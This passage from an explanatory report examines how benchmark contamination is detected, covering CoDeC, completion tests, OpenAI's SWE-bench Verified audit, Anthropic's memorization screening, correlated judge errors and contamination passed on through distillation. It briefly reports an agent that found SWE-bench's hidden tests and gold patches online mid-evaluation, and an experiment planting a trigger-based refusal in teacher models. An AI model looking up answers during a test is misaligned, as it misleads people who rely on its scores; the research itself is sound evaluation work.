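3. Subtract the first value from the second to get the change, Δ(x).
4. Repeat this for every item. The contamination score is the share of items for which Δ(x) is negative.

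If the average for an item rises from −2.0 to −1.8, Δ is +0.2 and the item does not count towards the score. If it falls from −2.0 to −2.1, Δ is −0.1 and the item counts. If the average falls for 850 of a benchmark's 1,000 items, the benchmark's score is 85%.

The added item usually helps when a model has not seen the benchmark, because it reveals the format, vocabulary and style. For example, the model Pythia had not trained on one dataset of school maths questions. Adding a question about tickets to a ball game made it more confident in another about the number of pupils in a class. But its confidence in a physics abstract from its training data fell when another abstract from that data came first. Zawalski and colleagues think that a model has already learned the style of text it has trained on, and that the extra text interferes with its recall of the exact words.

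The CoDeC paper reports an AUC of 99.9% across 13 models with known training data. This means CoDeC gives a dataset the model trained on a higher score than one it didn't train on 99.9% of the time. A method based only on the model's average loss reached an AUC of 75.7%. As a guide, the paper treats CoDeC scores above 80% as strong evidence of contamination and scores below 60% as no evidence.

The 99.9% applies to whole datasets, and the two groups of datasets were quite different. Those the models had seen were mostly parts of large training corpora, such as Wikipedia and GitHub. The unseen ones included recent benchmarks, a log of internal messages, and books recently added to the online library Project Gutenberg. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, ran a harder test. They compared the training and held-out test splits of four kinds of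 text from the Pile, Pythia's training corpus. CoDeC flagged both splits of every kind at each of four Pythia sizes, so it was right in 16 of 32 cases.

CoDeC therefore seems to detect familiarity with a kind of text more than exposure to particular items. This helps it detect training on reworded items, which raised scores in Zawalski and colleagues' experiments. But a model can also get a high CoDeC score on a benchmark's test questions after training only on the benchmark's separate training questions.

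CoDeC can sometimes tell two splits of a benchmark apart, as with Qwen2.5 and GSM8K. Qwen's developers say they trained on the GSM8K training set after removing questions that overlapped with the test. The smallest chat model listed, with 1.5 billion parameters, had a CoDeC score of 100% on the training questions and 27% on the test questions. The 72-billion-parameter model scored only 45% on the same training questions, which counts as no evidence of contamination under the paper's thresholds, even though the developers included the data on purpose. Zawalski and colleagues suggest that larger models depend less on memorized details.

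CoDeC can also wrongly indicate contamination. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, scored above 99% on every dataset because OpenAI had tuned it so heavily for chat and reasoning that any extra text lowered its confidence. CoDeC also needs the model's token probabilities, which companies with closed models often don't provide.

### What a positive and a negative result are worth

A positive result is strong evidence of contamination when the missing text is long and the model fails on comparable new problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B meets both conditions. Given the first 60% of each question, it completed more than half of those in MATH-500 exactly, but none in AIME 2025. That gap is hard to explain unless the model saw the MATH-500 problems in training.

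When a model is given the first 80% of a question, even an exact completion can be very weak evidence that it trained on that question. Olmo 3 exactly completed 11.0% of MATH-500, or 55 problems, but it also completed 11.7% of the AIME problems. Flags on single items are even weaker evidence. Suppose a model has trained on 5% of a benchmark and recites half of those items when given the first 80%. If it also guesses the endings of 8.6% of the other items, about three out of four flags will be false.

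A true positive shows that the question was in the model's training data, but not how much that raised the model's score. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* has a similar warning about CoDeC on its project page, which is that a model may recognize a question's format without having seen the answer. Measuring the gain requires other evidence, such as scores on new problems of the same difficulty.

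A negative result is much weaker evidence than a positive one. It can mean that the test was not in the training data, that later training suppressed the recitation, or that the prompt failed to bring it out. A tester can reduce the chance of a failed prompt by trying more prompts, as OpenAI did in its audit of SWE-bench Verified, where it had another model question the tested models over several turns. Testing the base model also helps where the developer has released one, since Qwen3's base models recited far more than its chat models did.

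Completion tests are weakest on reworded items, which developers began using judges to detect. A model trained on a paraphrase or translation of a question may have learned the answer without training on the original wording. Soofi S, for instance, was trained on reworded GPQA questions, so it could well fail to complete the originals.

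## OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes a more persistent method than a single completion prompt. One model questions another about a test task over many turns, and a judge model grades the responses. OpenAI published the results to explain why it had stopped reporting scores on a benchmark it had created.

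### A test made from public bug fixes

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. Each task is based on an issue, which is a bug report or feature request, and the code change that resolved it. The tested model gets the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and has to write a patch, a set of changes to the code. The benchmark then runs tests that the model hasn't seen. The original change, called the gold patch, is the reference solution.

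SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 of these tasks that OpenAI selected in 2024 with the help of software engineers. OpenAI later had engineers re-examine 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently. They found that 59.4% of these tasks had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible to pass.

Those faults led OpenAI to the first signs of contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests for a change to the web framework Django require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentions a parameter of that name, added to Django around version 4.1 or 4.2. A programmer who knew only the task description would have had little reason to choose that name.

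### A questioner that holds the answer

OpenAI then ran an automated audit of all 500 tasks on three models: GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. It wanted to exclude reasoning models, and it acknowledges that the three probably differ in ability. GPT-5 asked the questions. The procedure for each task and model was:

1. Give GPT-5 the task's ID, description, gold patch and tests.
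2. Let GPT-5 write a prompt to draw out what the other model remembers. It can also write that model's standing instructions and the first words of its reply.
3. Have a judge model label how much new information about the task the reply contains, and rate the contamination on a scale from "none" to "strong".
4. Let GPT-5 change its approach in light of earlier replies, for up to 15 turns.
5. If the rating is "strong", have another judge check that GPT-5 did not give too much away.

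People then reviewed the "strong" examples that OpenAI published. OpenAI mentions no human review of the other verdicts.

GPT-5 wrote the first words of Claude's and Gemini's replies, a promise to be precise about the wording. This makes it harder for a model to say that it doesn't remember, but it may also encourage the model to invent something, so the auditors have to compare every reply with the real text.

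The greater danger is that the questioner gives away the answer. GPT-5 sees the gold patch and can hint at the fix without quoting it. The first judge is supposed to credit only new information, and the second checks for leaks. But OpenAI doesn't say how much leaked information is "too much", or how often the second judge rejected an example. A questioner that saw only the task's ID and description could not leak the patch from its prompt, though it might have memorized the patch in training.

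### What the three models recited

The example for GPT-5.2 is a Django task about a login function that queried the database even without a username. GPT-5 gave GPT-5.2 the task's ID and most of its title, and asked for the full sentence and the code change. GPT-5.2 named the right file and function, and added a check that stops the login if the username or the password is missing. The password check is the stronger evidence of contamination because the hint mentioned only the username, although a careful programmer might have included it too.

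OpenAI describes GPT-5.2's output as the exact gold patch, but GPT-5.2 produced the right condition and put the check in a different place. Some sites identify users by another field, such as an email address, and Django's function looks for that field when it receives no username. The gold patch runs its check after this lookup. GPT-5.2's patch runs it before, so it would reject every login on a site that passes an email address in place of a username.

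The example for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from Astropy, a library for astronomers. The fix stops the library from automatically converting a certain kind of data. GPT-5 prompted Claude with a description of that change and a request for the file, the function, the comment above the relevant code and the code itself. Claude gave all four, reproducing a two-line comment and four lines of code word for word.

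Nobody could guess a comment that exactly, so Claude must have memorized it. Its reply is good evidence that Astropy's source code was in its training data, but poor evidence that it had learned the solution. The gold patch deletes these lines, which were part of Astropy before the fix, so any model that attempts the task can read them in the files it receives. GPT-5's question had also revealed what the fix was meant to stop.

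Gemini's example is the most convincing evidence of contamination. GPT-5 asked it for the task and the patch, giving it only the ID `django__django-11099`, which names the project but doesn't describe the bug. Gemini described the bug, which let usernames end in a line break, and the fix, which replaces `$` with `\Z` at the end of two search patterns. The change works because `$` in Python also matches just before a final line break, while `\Z` matches only at the very end of the text. Gemini got the file, both patterns and the line numbers right, but the title slightly wrong.

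### Examples without rates

OpenAI concludes that all the models it tested had seen at least some of the problems and solutions in training, but doesn't say how many. The audit covered 1,500 combinations of task and model. The post shows three of them and doesn't give the share of the 1,500 that the judge rated "strong". OpenAI also reports evidence that models are more likely to solve tasks they have seen, but gives no figures, so a reader can't tell whether a score of 80% would be 78% or 50% without contamination.

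The audit also lacks a control group. OpenAI could have run the same procedure on bug fixes that programmers wrote after the models' training data ended, where every "strong" rating would be a false positive. Even rare false positives add up over 15 turns. If the judge wrongly rated 1% of replies as "strong", and its errors were independent, it would wrongly flag about 70 of the 500 tasks for each model. The second judge might not catch these errors, since it looks for leaks from GPT-5.

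SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind, is the nearest thing to a control. OpenAI's procedure found significantly fewer and less serious cases there, so the judge evidently does not rate everything as contaminated. OpenAI also reports that no model reproduced a complete gold patch from SWE-bench Pro. But those patches are longer and change several files, so a model would be less likely to reproduce one in full even if it had trained on it.

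OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, reports that an audit had found that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's public tasks were broken. He criticizes OpenAI for not publishing its labels for individual tasks in either audit. With those labels, other researchers could compare scores on the contaminated tasks with scores on the rest.

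### Anthropic's check of finished patches

In April 2026, Anthropic published a comparison of that kind for its own models in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document on the model's abilities and risks. The check starts from the patches the models wrote for the benchmark tasks. It covers SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual, which uses nine programming languages. Anthropic had filtered its training data to remove benchmark material, but it still saw signs of memorization in all three benchmarks.

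The auditor, itself a Claude model, compares each patch with the gold patch and estimates the probability of memorization, from 0 to 1. It looks for signs such as:

- code identical to the gold patch where other approaches were possible
- distinctive comments that match those in the gold patch.

Anthropic tells the auditor to discount similarities that any competent programmer would produce given the constraints of the problem. A separate rule, which doesn't use a language model, flags patches that share a lot of comment text with the reference.

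Anthropic ran both checks on every attempt by every model it compared. If any attempt was flagged, it dropped the problem for all of them. At its reference threshold of 0.7, this removed 8–15% of each benchmark, and Mythos Preview's lead over the older Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 percentage points. The last column below subtracts those 3.5 points from each lead, which gives the smallest lead that could remain:

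| Benchmark | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | Lead | Lead without flagged problems, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 93.9 | 80.8 | 13.1 | 9.6 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 87.3 | 77.8 | 9.5 | 6.0 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 77.8 | 53.4 | 24.4 | 20.9 |

Anthropic also tried every other threshold. Mythos Preview stayed well ahead at each one, apart from noise when fewer than about 30 problems were left. Anthropic concludes that memorization does not explain the improvement, and adds that the model also did better on internal benchmarks that are not in any training data.

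But the lead was much larger on the flagged problems than on the others. If dropping a share q of the problems reduces the lead by d points, the lead on the dropped problems exceeds the lead on the rest by d / q. With d = 3.5, the difference is 23 points if q is 15% and 44 points if q is 8%. Anthropic says its results are consistent with Mythos Preview having memorized some of the harder flagged problems, which the older models could not solve on their own.

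Memorization need not explain all of this gap. Failed patches seldom look like the gold patch, so the auditor mostly flags problems that some model has solved. Because Mythos Preview solved the most, dropping the flagged problems would reduce its lead somewhat even if it had memorized nothing, which makes Anthropic's test stricter than it looks.

### Memory that leaves no matching code

The auditor is weaker when a model has memorized what the tests require but writes its own code to satisfy them. For example, GPT-5.2 needed to recall only the name `edit_only`, and the rest of its patch could have looked nothing like the reference. A check for copied code and comments might well miss this contamination, even though the memorized name could determine whether the patch passes the tests.

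Judging by the scores, this may matter. OpenAI's engineers found serious faults in about 82 tasks of SWE-bench Verified (59.4% of 138). Mythos Preview failed only about 30 of the benchmark's 500 tasks on average. Even if all its failures were among these 82, it passed more than 50 tasks that the engineers considered extremely difficult or impossible. Either the engineers were too pessimistic, or the model inferred the unstated requirements from the project's code, or it had memorized them. Anthropic could narrow this down by reporting how many of the faulty tasks its auditor flagged and how Mythos Preview scored on the rest.

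Anthropic also doesn't report testing the auditor on patches whose origin is known. Fixes written after a model's training would provide cases without memorization. To create cases with memorization, a developer could train a small model on some gold patches and see how many of its answers the auditor recognized. Until someone runs such tests, the auditor's probability of 0.7 can't be taken to mean that seven in ten such patches came from memory. Trying every threshold addresses the choice of cutoff, but it doesn't help with patches that the auditor mistakenly scores near zero.

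An outside comparison, *How good is Mythos?*, found that Mythos Preview was a month or two ahead of the general trend on many benchmarks and about three months ahead on SWE-bench Pro. It mentions possible memorization as a concern, but the larger lead could equally mean the model is especially good at programming.

### One natural solution

Two programmers who fix the same bug often write the same code. How much a match reveals depends on how likely it would be without any memory of the fix:

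odds of memory after the match = odds before × P(match if remembered) / P(match if not remembered)

If half of all competent programmers would change `$` to `\Z` in the Django task after reading the bug report, and a model that remembers the fix always would, the likelihood ratio is 1 / 0.5 = 2. A match then only doubles the odds that the model remembers the fix. But Gemini did not have the bug report. The chance of reaching the same change from an ID alone is perhaps one in a million, which makes the ratio a million. A match is therefore strong evidence in OpenAI's audit but almost worthless in Anthropic's, where the model has read the issue and the surrounding code.

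Anthropic's auditor gives weight to comments because a bug may have only one sensible fix, but a comment can describe that fix in many ways. The auditor is told to discount obvious solutions, so it will miss some patches that a model memorized. Those errors should have little effect on the score, because a model that could easily work out the fix would probably have passed anyway.

A model can also reproduce the reference solution from memory when it didn't need to. In one case Anthropic describes, Mythos Preview worked out a solution, built it and tested it, then seemed to recall the reference and reproduced its helper functions exactly. The auditor would be right to flag this patch, but the model might have passed with its first solution.

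A third way to arrive at the gold patch is to look it up during the test. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, describes an agent that found a copy of SWE-bench online, with the hidden tests and the gold patch. A reviewer can distinguish this from memorization by reading the record of what the agent did during the run, but not by comparing finished patches.

### Learning the fix from the project itself

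A model can also learn these fixes without training on SWE-bench, because the issues, patches and tests all come from GitHub. Any later copy of Django contains the corrected username check, and Django's release notes describe `edit_only`. Even the ID that Gemini received combines the project's name with the number of the original change on GitHub. So none of OpenAI's three examples shows whether a model learned from the benchmark or from the project.

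As with the duplicates in Olmo 3's data, the source of the contamination hardly affects the score but matters a great deal for decontamination. OpenAI advises people who publish benchmarks to protect them with passwords, and model developers to filter strictly for canary strings, which are unique markers placed in benchmark files so that developers can find and remove them. These measures can keep out copies of the benchmark, but the fixes also appear in Django's own files, which contain no such marker. To remove the fixes as well, a developer would have to delete every later version of the projects, along with their release notes and much of the discussion about them, which would make the model worse at helping people who use Django.

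Under the test that Angulo and colleagues propose, the `edit_only` case would not be contamination, because keeping the benchmark out of the training data would not have prevented it. The case still makes SWE-bench Verified a poor measure of how a model would do on unfamiliar software. Brand and Denain, who reviewed the benchmark for the research group Epoch AI, rate its contamination risk as high and describe its tasks as mostly simple bug fixes in familiar open-source projects. A model working on a private company's unfamiliar code can't rely on release notes it has read.

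Public availability doesn't prove memorization either. *AgentSeal*, a tool that searches public code for the tasks and gold patches of SWE-bench Pro, comes with a warning that it measures only the conditions that make contamination possible. Anthropic's card gives an example from CharXiv Reasoning, a benchmark of questions about charts in scientific papers. Most of the questions and answers were in Anthropic's training data. But when Anthropic's staff altered 100 of the questions so that the answers changed, Mythos Preview and two models from other companies scored higher on the altered versions than on the originals. If the models had memorized any of the original answers, this does not seem to have helped them much. OpenAI has no comparable experiment for SWE-bench Verified, where altering a task would mean changing a real project and its tests.

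### Auditing a competitor

OpenAI had a commercial interest in the outcome. The best score it cites for SWE-bench Verified, 80.9%, belonged to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. This follows because Anthropic reported 80.8% for Opus 4.6, and Latent Space's *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*, which introduces an interview with two OpenAI researchers, says that Opus 4.6 scored 0.1 points below its predecessor. On SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended instead, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 led Opus 4.6 by 57.7% to 53.4% in April.

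The best safeguard against bias is that OpenAI published evidence against its own model. The post begins its discussion of contamination with GPT-5.2, and it prints the prompts and replies for all three models next to the gold patches, so readers can check its claims. The evidence about Claude is weaker than OpenAI says. Readers can't check how OpenAI chose the examples, or whether GPT-5 was better at getting answers out of one company's models than another's.

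Anthropic's screening has the opposite problem, because the company uses it to defend its own results, with a judge from the same family as the models being checked. Anthropic has also published less about later models. When it released Claude Opus 4.7 in April, it said in a footnote that the model's lead over Opus 4.6 held without the flagged problems, but gave no figures. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 reports 88.6% on SWE-bench Verified and refers readers to the Mythos Preview card for the screening. In the June card for Mythos 5, Anthropic reports 95.5% and refers readers to the same card. Anthropic gives no new score without flagged problems in the SWE-bench section of either card, although a newer model may have memorized different fixes. By September, Anthropic had dropped SWE-bench Verified from its results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos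 5.1 still reports 81.2% on SWE-bench Pro, and its section on that benchmark does not mention memorization.

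## When the judge has learned the test

Llama 3.1 405B judged problems that it had written itself for OpenMathInstruct-2, and Anthropic had one Claude model check the patches of others. Both are cases of circularity, in which a check depends on a model that is not independent of what it checks. People often treat circularity as one problem, but it takes four forms, which affect different checks:

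| Form of circularity | What could go wrong | Checks it affects |
|---|---|---|
| The judge has memorized the benchmark | It fills in missing text, or takes familiar wording for a leak | Any judge that compares training data with a public benchmark |
| The judge and the writer of the data are the same or related models | It repeats the writer's mistakes, or favours the writer's text | OpenMathInstruct-2, the 2023 test of the LLM decontaminator, Anthropic's check of patches |
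| Two judges share blind spots | The second confirms the first one's errors | The two Gemini judges in the Olmo 3 search, the second judge in OpenAI's audit |
| A model supplies the evidence about its own training | A good guess looks like memory, or later training hides the memory | Completion tests, CoDeC, OpenAI's audit |

### A judge that remembers the benchmark

MMLU, MATH and GPQA have been on the web for years, so a recent judge has probably trained on some of their questions. This doesn't necessarily affect its verdicts, because the prompt contains both the benchmark question and the training text, and comparing them doesn't require knowing the benchmark.

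Having memorized the test may even help a judge. The judge for OpenMathInstruct-2 might have got the cubic equation right if it had already known the answer to the test item, because it would have had only one problem to solve. A judge might also find it easier to recognize a question it knows when that question has been translated or given a new setting.

But memory could mislead a judge when a text resembles a known question without revealing it. Suppose a judge has memorized the question in which the baker "sells 70 rolls" and is given a training text in which the baker "sells all but 70 rolls". It may miss the change because the rest matches what it memorized. Memory could also mislead a judge when a text is cropped. The words "A baker fills 12 trays" reveal almost nothing about the test question, but a judge that has memorized the full question might fill in the rest and call the text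 a leak. NVIDIA counted all its cropped questions as contaminated, so in its test, flagging such a text would have raised the judge's recall.

No one seems to have published a direct measurement of how memorizing a benchmark changes a judge's contamination verdicts. The closest evidence comes from grading. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, gave 13 models a question, a reference answer and a sentence that answered the question. The models had to decide whether the sentence was correct according to the reference. The researchers then replaced the reference with a wrong answer of the same type, drawn at random from the dataset. A sentence that repeated the wrong answer now deserved a pass, and the true answer deserved a fail. These are the percentages of correct verdicts on SciQ, a set of science questions:

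| Grader | Original reference | Wrong reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0 | 36.2 |
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning first | 99.0 | 85.2 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 |

A grader that failed every sentence would score 50%, because half of the sentences don't match the reference. Llama 3.3 70B, which was also the judge for DeepMath-103K and TextbookReasoning, scored below 50%, so it must sometimes have passed the true answer against its instructions. The accuracy gap almost disappeared when the researchers used a wrong reference that agreed with what the grader had learned. The graders could therefore follow the instructions, but not reliably when the reference contradicted what they had learned.

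Memory could plausibly distort older judges' verdicts in the same way. The risk is probably smaller for current judges, since GPT-5 lost only 2.3 points and Qwen3 lost far less when it reasoned first. The conflict is also milder for a contamination judge, because neither text it is given has to contradict anything it has learned.

A direct test would not be hard to run. Researchers could fine-tune an open model on half of a benchmark, then have the original and the fine-tuned model judge paraphrases, crops and near-misses of both halves. If the fine-tuning changed the verdicts only on the half it covered, memory would be the likely cause.

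### A judge related to the writer

A model that rewords a test question without recognizing it may also fail to recognize it when acting as the judge, so the contaminated text stays in the data. Measured recall may also be too high when one model both rewords test questions and judges the results, as GPT-4 may have done in 2023, because the judge is tested only on the kinds of rewording it would produce itself.

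Most evidence on related models comes from contests between chatbots, where the verdict is partly a matter of taste. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, tested whether judges favour models that trained on the judge's own writing:

1. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts.
2. The team fine-tuned a separate copy of a smaller model, called the student, on each set of answers.
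3. Two students at a time answered questions from two public benchmarks, and the models that had written their training data picked the better answers.

The leakage score is based on the percentage by which each judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' rates for that student. If GPT-4o prefers its student 60% of the time and Gemini prefers that student 40% of the time, the average is 50% and the excess is (60 − 50) / 50 = 20%. The score is the mean of this excess for the two students.

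With Mistral 7B as the student, and GPT-4o and Gemini as the original writers and judges, the score depended on how closely the writer and the judge were related:

| Relation between writer and judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had trained on the judge's outputs | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Older series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

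Using a different model as the judge therefore may not help much if one of the two learned from the other.

The bias was uneven across the two student models and three pairs of judges, though. The four combinations that included Gemini had bias scores between 16% and 28%, while the two that paired GPT-4o with Llama had scores close to zero. Much of the effect may have come from Gemini or its students.

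Style explains part of this bias. When another model rewrote the answers to remove stylistic habits, the score for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Leakage was lowest on questions with a definite answer, such as maths problems. Deciding whether one maths problem restates another is closer to solving one than to choosing the better of two essays, so a contamination judge should show less of this bias.

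NVIDIA acknowledges a similar risk in another part of *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*. Google's Gemma 4 31B translated English documents into twelve Indian languages, scored each translation from 0 to 100, then rewrote those below 75 and scored them again. NVIDIA notes that the model may favour its own translations, and people reviewed a sample. For ten other languages, NVIDIA used a separate translation model and used Gemma only as the judge.

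One early explanation for this favouritism was that judges recognize their own writing. Panickssery and colleagues reported in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) that three models could distinguish their own outputs from other texts with more than 50% accuracy. When they fine-tuned models to be better or worse at recognizing their own outputs, the models' preference for those outputs rose or fell in proportion.

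Later work weakened that explanation. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argued that a judge may choose its own wrong answer simply because it can't tell that the answer is wrong. They repeated the experiments of four earlier papers with an extra control. Where the judge's own answer was the worse of two, they replaced it with an equally poor answer from another model and ran the comparison again. About half of the earlier results lost statistical significance. On one set of open-ended questions, Qwen2.5 7B gave its own inferior answers an average preference of 37.6%, only 4.9 percentage points more than it gave equally poor answers from other models.

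*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) also reports no significant self-preference after controlling for quality and how harshly each judge scored. But labeling a text as the judge's own or someone else's did change the scores, so a contamination prompt should leave out the name of the model that wrote the data.

If these later studies are right, the fact that Llama couldn't always solve the problems it judged for OpenMathInstruct-2 may matter more than the fact that it wrote them. Another model of similar ability might well make the same mistakes.

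### Two judges with the same blind spots

A second judge can catch what the first one misses only if it misses different texts. Suppose two judges each miss 20% of contaminated texts, and a developer deletes every text that either one flags. If their misses are independent, 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the contaminated texts get past both. If the second judge misses 60% of the texts that the first one missed, 0.2 × 0.6 = 12% get past both.

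Studies of other tasks suggest that overlap of this kind is normal. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had made them.

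Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity with a score that allows for chance agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Take two models that each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, both would be right on 64% of the questions and would pick the same wrong option on another 1.3%, so chance agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree on 75%, κ is about 0.28. (The full version also uses the probability that each model gives to every option.)

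Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark the answers of 39 models without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher marks to models whose answers resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. Qwen2.5 72B accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5 7B, but only 67% of those from the more accurate Llama 3.1 70B. In a separate comparison of 130 models, the mistakes of more capable models were more alike. Better judges may therefore miss fewer contaminated texts but be more likely to miss the same ones.

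The task closest to a contamination check appears in Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven families read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 people. The average correlation φ between two judges' errors was 0.39, from which Kohli calculated the number of independent votes that k judges are worth:

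k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

The panel's majority verdict was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and its best member was right on 71.8%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. People also disagreed about many of these pairs, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings, and the judges' errors might overlap less on clearer cases.

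A joint miss rate can also be calculated from a correlation. If two judges each miss a share p, and their misses have correlation φ, the share that both miss is p² + φp(1 − p). With p = 0.2 and φ = 0.39, that is 0.04 + 0.062, or about 10%, a little below the 12% in the example above.

Correlation matters even more when a second judge is used to remove false flags, as in the search of Olmo 3's data. In the earlier illustration, an independent second judge raised precision from 13% to 70%. With a correlation of 0.39, it would keep about 231 of the 545 false flags instead of 30, and precision would reach only 25%. The actual correlation between the two Gemini judges is unknown. The study also treated their labels as the truth when it tested word matching, so that test couldn't reveal errors that both judges made.

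Judges may share some errors because of the prompt. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with another type of automated judge and reports correlated errors across the two types. Its possible explanations include literal reading and conventions that the instructions left unstated, though the data couldn't separate the causes. Similarly, if a contamination prompt doesn't say whether a benchmark problem with changed numbers counts as contamination, several judges might make the same assumption, and their agreement would look like evidence that the assumption is correct.

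### A model asked about its own training

Model-side checks work without a judge that has good taste or independent errors, but they take their evidence from the model under suspicion. A model's statement about whether it trained on GPQA is weak evidence, because the model has no record of its training data to consult. Completion tests and OpenAI's audit therefore compare the model's output with the original text.

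Even a perfect completion may not show that a text was in the training data, as defined by word matching. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) describes models that completed passages word for word even though an n-gram rule classified those passages as absent from the training data. A search of the training data and a completion test can therefore produce opposite results for the same item even when both work as designed.

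Other checks, known as membership inference, try to establish whether a text was in the training set by looking for unusually high probabilities instead of recitation. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) reports that in a careful evaluation, most of these tests barely beat chance on large models. Many apparent successes came from comparing texts that also differed in date, source or style, so a test could succeed without detecting membership.

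In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by re-running a 50-billion-token stage of OLMo 2 1B's training, replacing some of the data with documents from 7,814 pairs matched by subject and difficulty. They compared the resulting model with the official one, which had otherwise seen the same data. With only 13 matched pairs, a test had an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on a collection of documents. For a single document, the evidence remained limited even with such a close comparison.

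The full post-training process left 89% of the average effect in place, whereas the R1-Distill models almost stopped completing MATH-500 questions after fine-tuning. Probabilities may therefore retain traces of contamination even after a model has mostly stopped reciting the questions. But an outsider rarely has a second model for comparison that differs from the first only in the suspect data.

### What a student learns from its teacher

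All the data-side checks work only if contamination leaves some text to find. Distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher model, can cause contamination without leaving any. If the teacher has trained on the test, the student may improve on the test without training on any of its questions.

Mansurov, Sakip and Aji (2024), in *Data Laundering*, demonstrated this deliberately. They trained a teacher on the questions and answers of GPQA Diamond, then used it to train a student on MedMCQA, a separate set of medical exam questions. The student learned from a mixture of two objectives:

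L = (1 − α) × L_hard + α × L_soft

L_hard measures the student's error against the correct medical answers, and L_soft measures how far the student's outputs are from the teacher's numerical scores for the options. The weight α balances the two.

The student was a two-layer version of BERT, an early and very small language model. After ordinary training on the medical questions, it scored 25.8% on GPQA, about what guessing would give. After distillation from the contaminated teacher, it scored 73.9%, close to the 77.3% of OpenAI's o1, then a leading model. Even with α at 0.1, so that training relied mostly on the correct medical answers, it scored 48.5%.

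Similarity between the medical questions and GPQA may explain part of the result, but not all of it. Distillation on RACE, a set of reading-comprehension questions with almost no close matches in GPQA, still gave 69.2%. A judge could read every question in either training set, correctly find no leak, and miss the contamination.

The 2024 experiment gave the student the teacher's scores for every option, which contain more information than written text. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) tested whether written text is enough. They fine-tuned Qwen and Gemma teachers on GPQA's main set, which includes the Diamond questions, and had them generate either answers to general prompts or sequences of numbers. They then trained four students on 3,000 of these texts. The students' average score on GPQA Diamond rose from 26.3% to 31.1%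 with the general answers and to 29.4% with the numbers.

These gains are too small to establish that test answers passed through unrelated text. The team also trained its smallest student on the outputs of a clean teacher, which had not seen the benchmark:

| Benchmark | Training texts | Clean teacher | Benchmark-trained teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Number sequences | 28.3 | 29.8 |
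| GPQA Diamond | General answers | 26.3 | 31.3 |
| ARC-Challenge | Number sequences | 47.4 | 56.3 |
| ARC-Challenge | General answers | 49.2 | 57.3 |

The difference on GPQA's 198 questions is three questions with number sequences and ten with general answers. Most of the results come from a single training run, so either difference could be due to chance. The gains on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, are much more convincing because the test is larger. But that teacher had trained only on ARC's separate training questions, so the students could not have inherited memorized test answers. They probably inherited some skill at this kind of exam.

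Another of the team's experiments supports that reading. They trained teachers to refuse any request that contained a certain trigger. Students trained on the teachers' written outputs almost never learned to do the same, but students trained on the teachers' full probabilities for general prompts did, in up to 85.5% of cases. Like the triggered refusal, a memorized answer appears only in response to a particular prompt. Written text on other subjects may therefore pass on general exam skill more readily than specific answers, while full probabilities can pass on both.

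This limits what a clean dataset can prove. NVIDIA distilled both Nemotron 3.5 models from larger Nemotron models for a trillion tokens before the post-training that its judge checked. For Lightning, it used the teacher's 128 highest-scoring options at each step. Nothing indicates that the teachers had learned a benchmark, but a search of the post-training data couldn't reveal it if they had. A completion test might also miss it, because the student never saw the benchmark's wording. A developer could instead check the teacher's data, or distil a second student from a clean teacher and compare the two students' scores.

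### What each remedy leaves untouched

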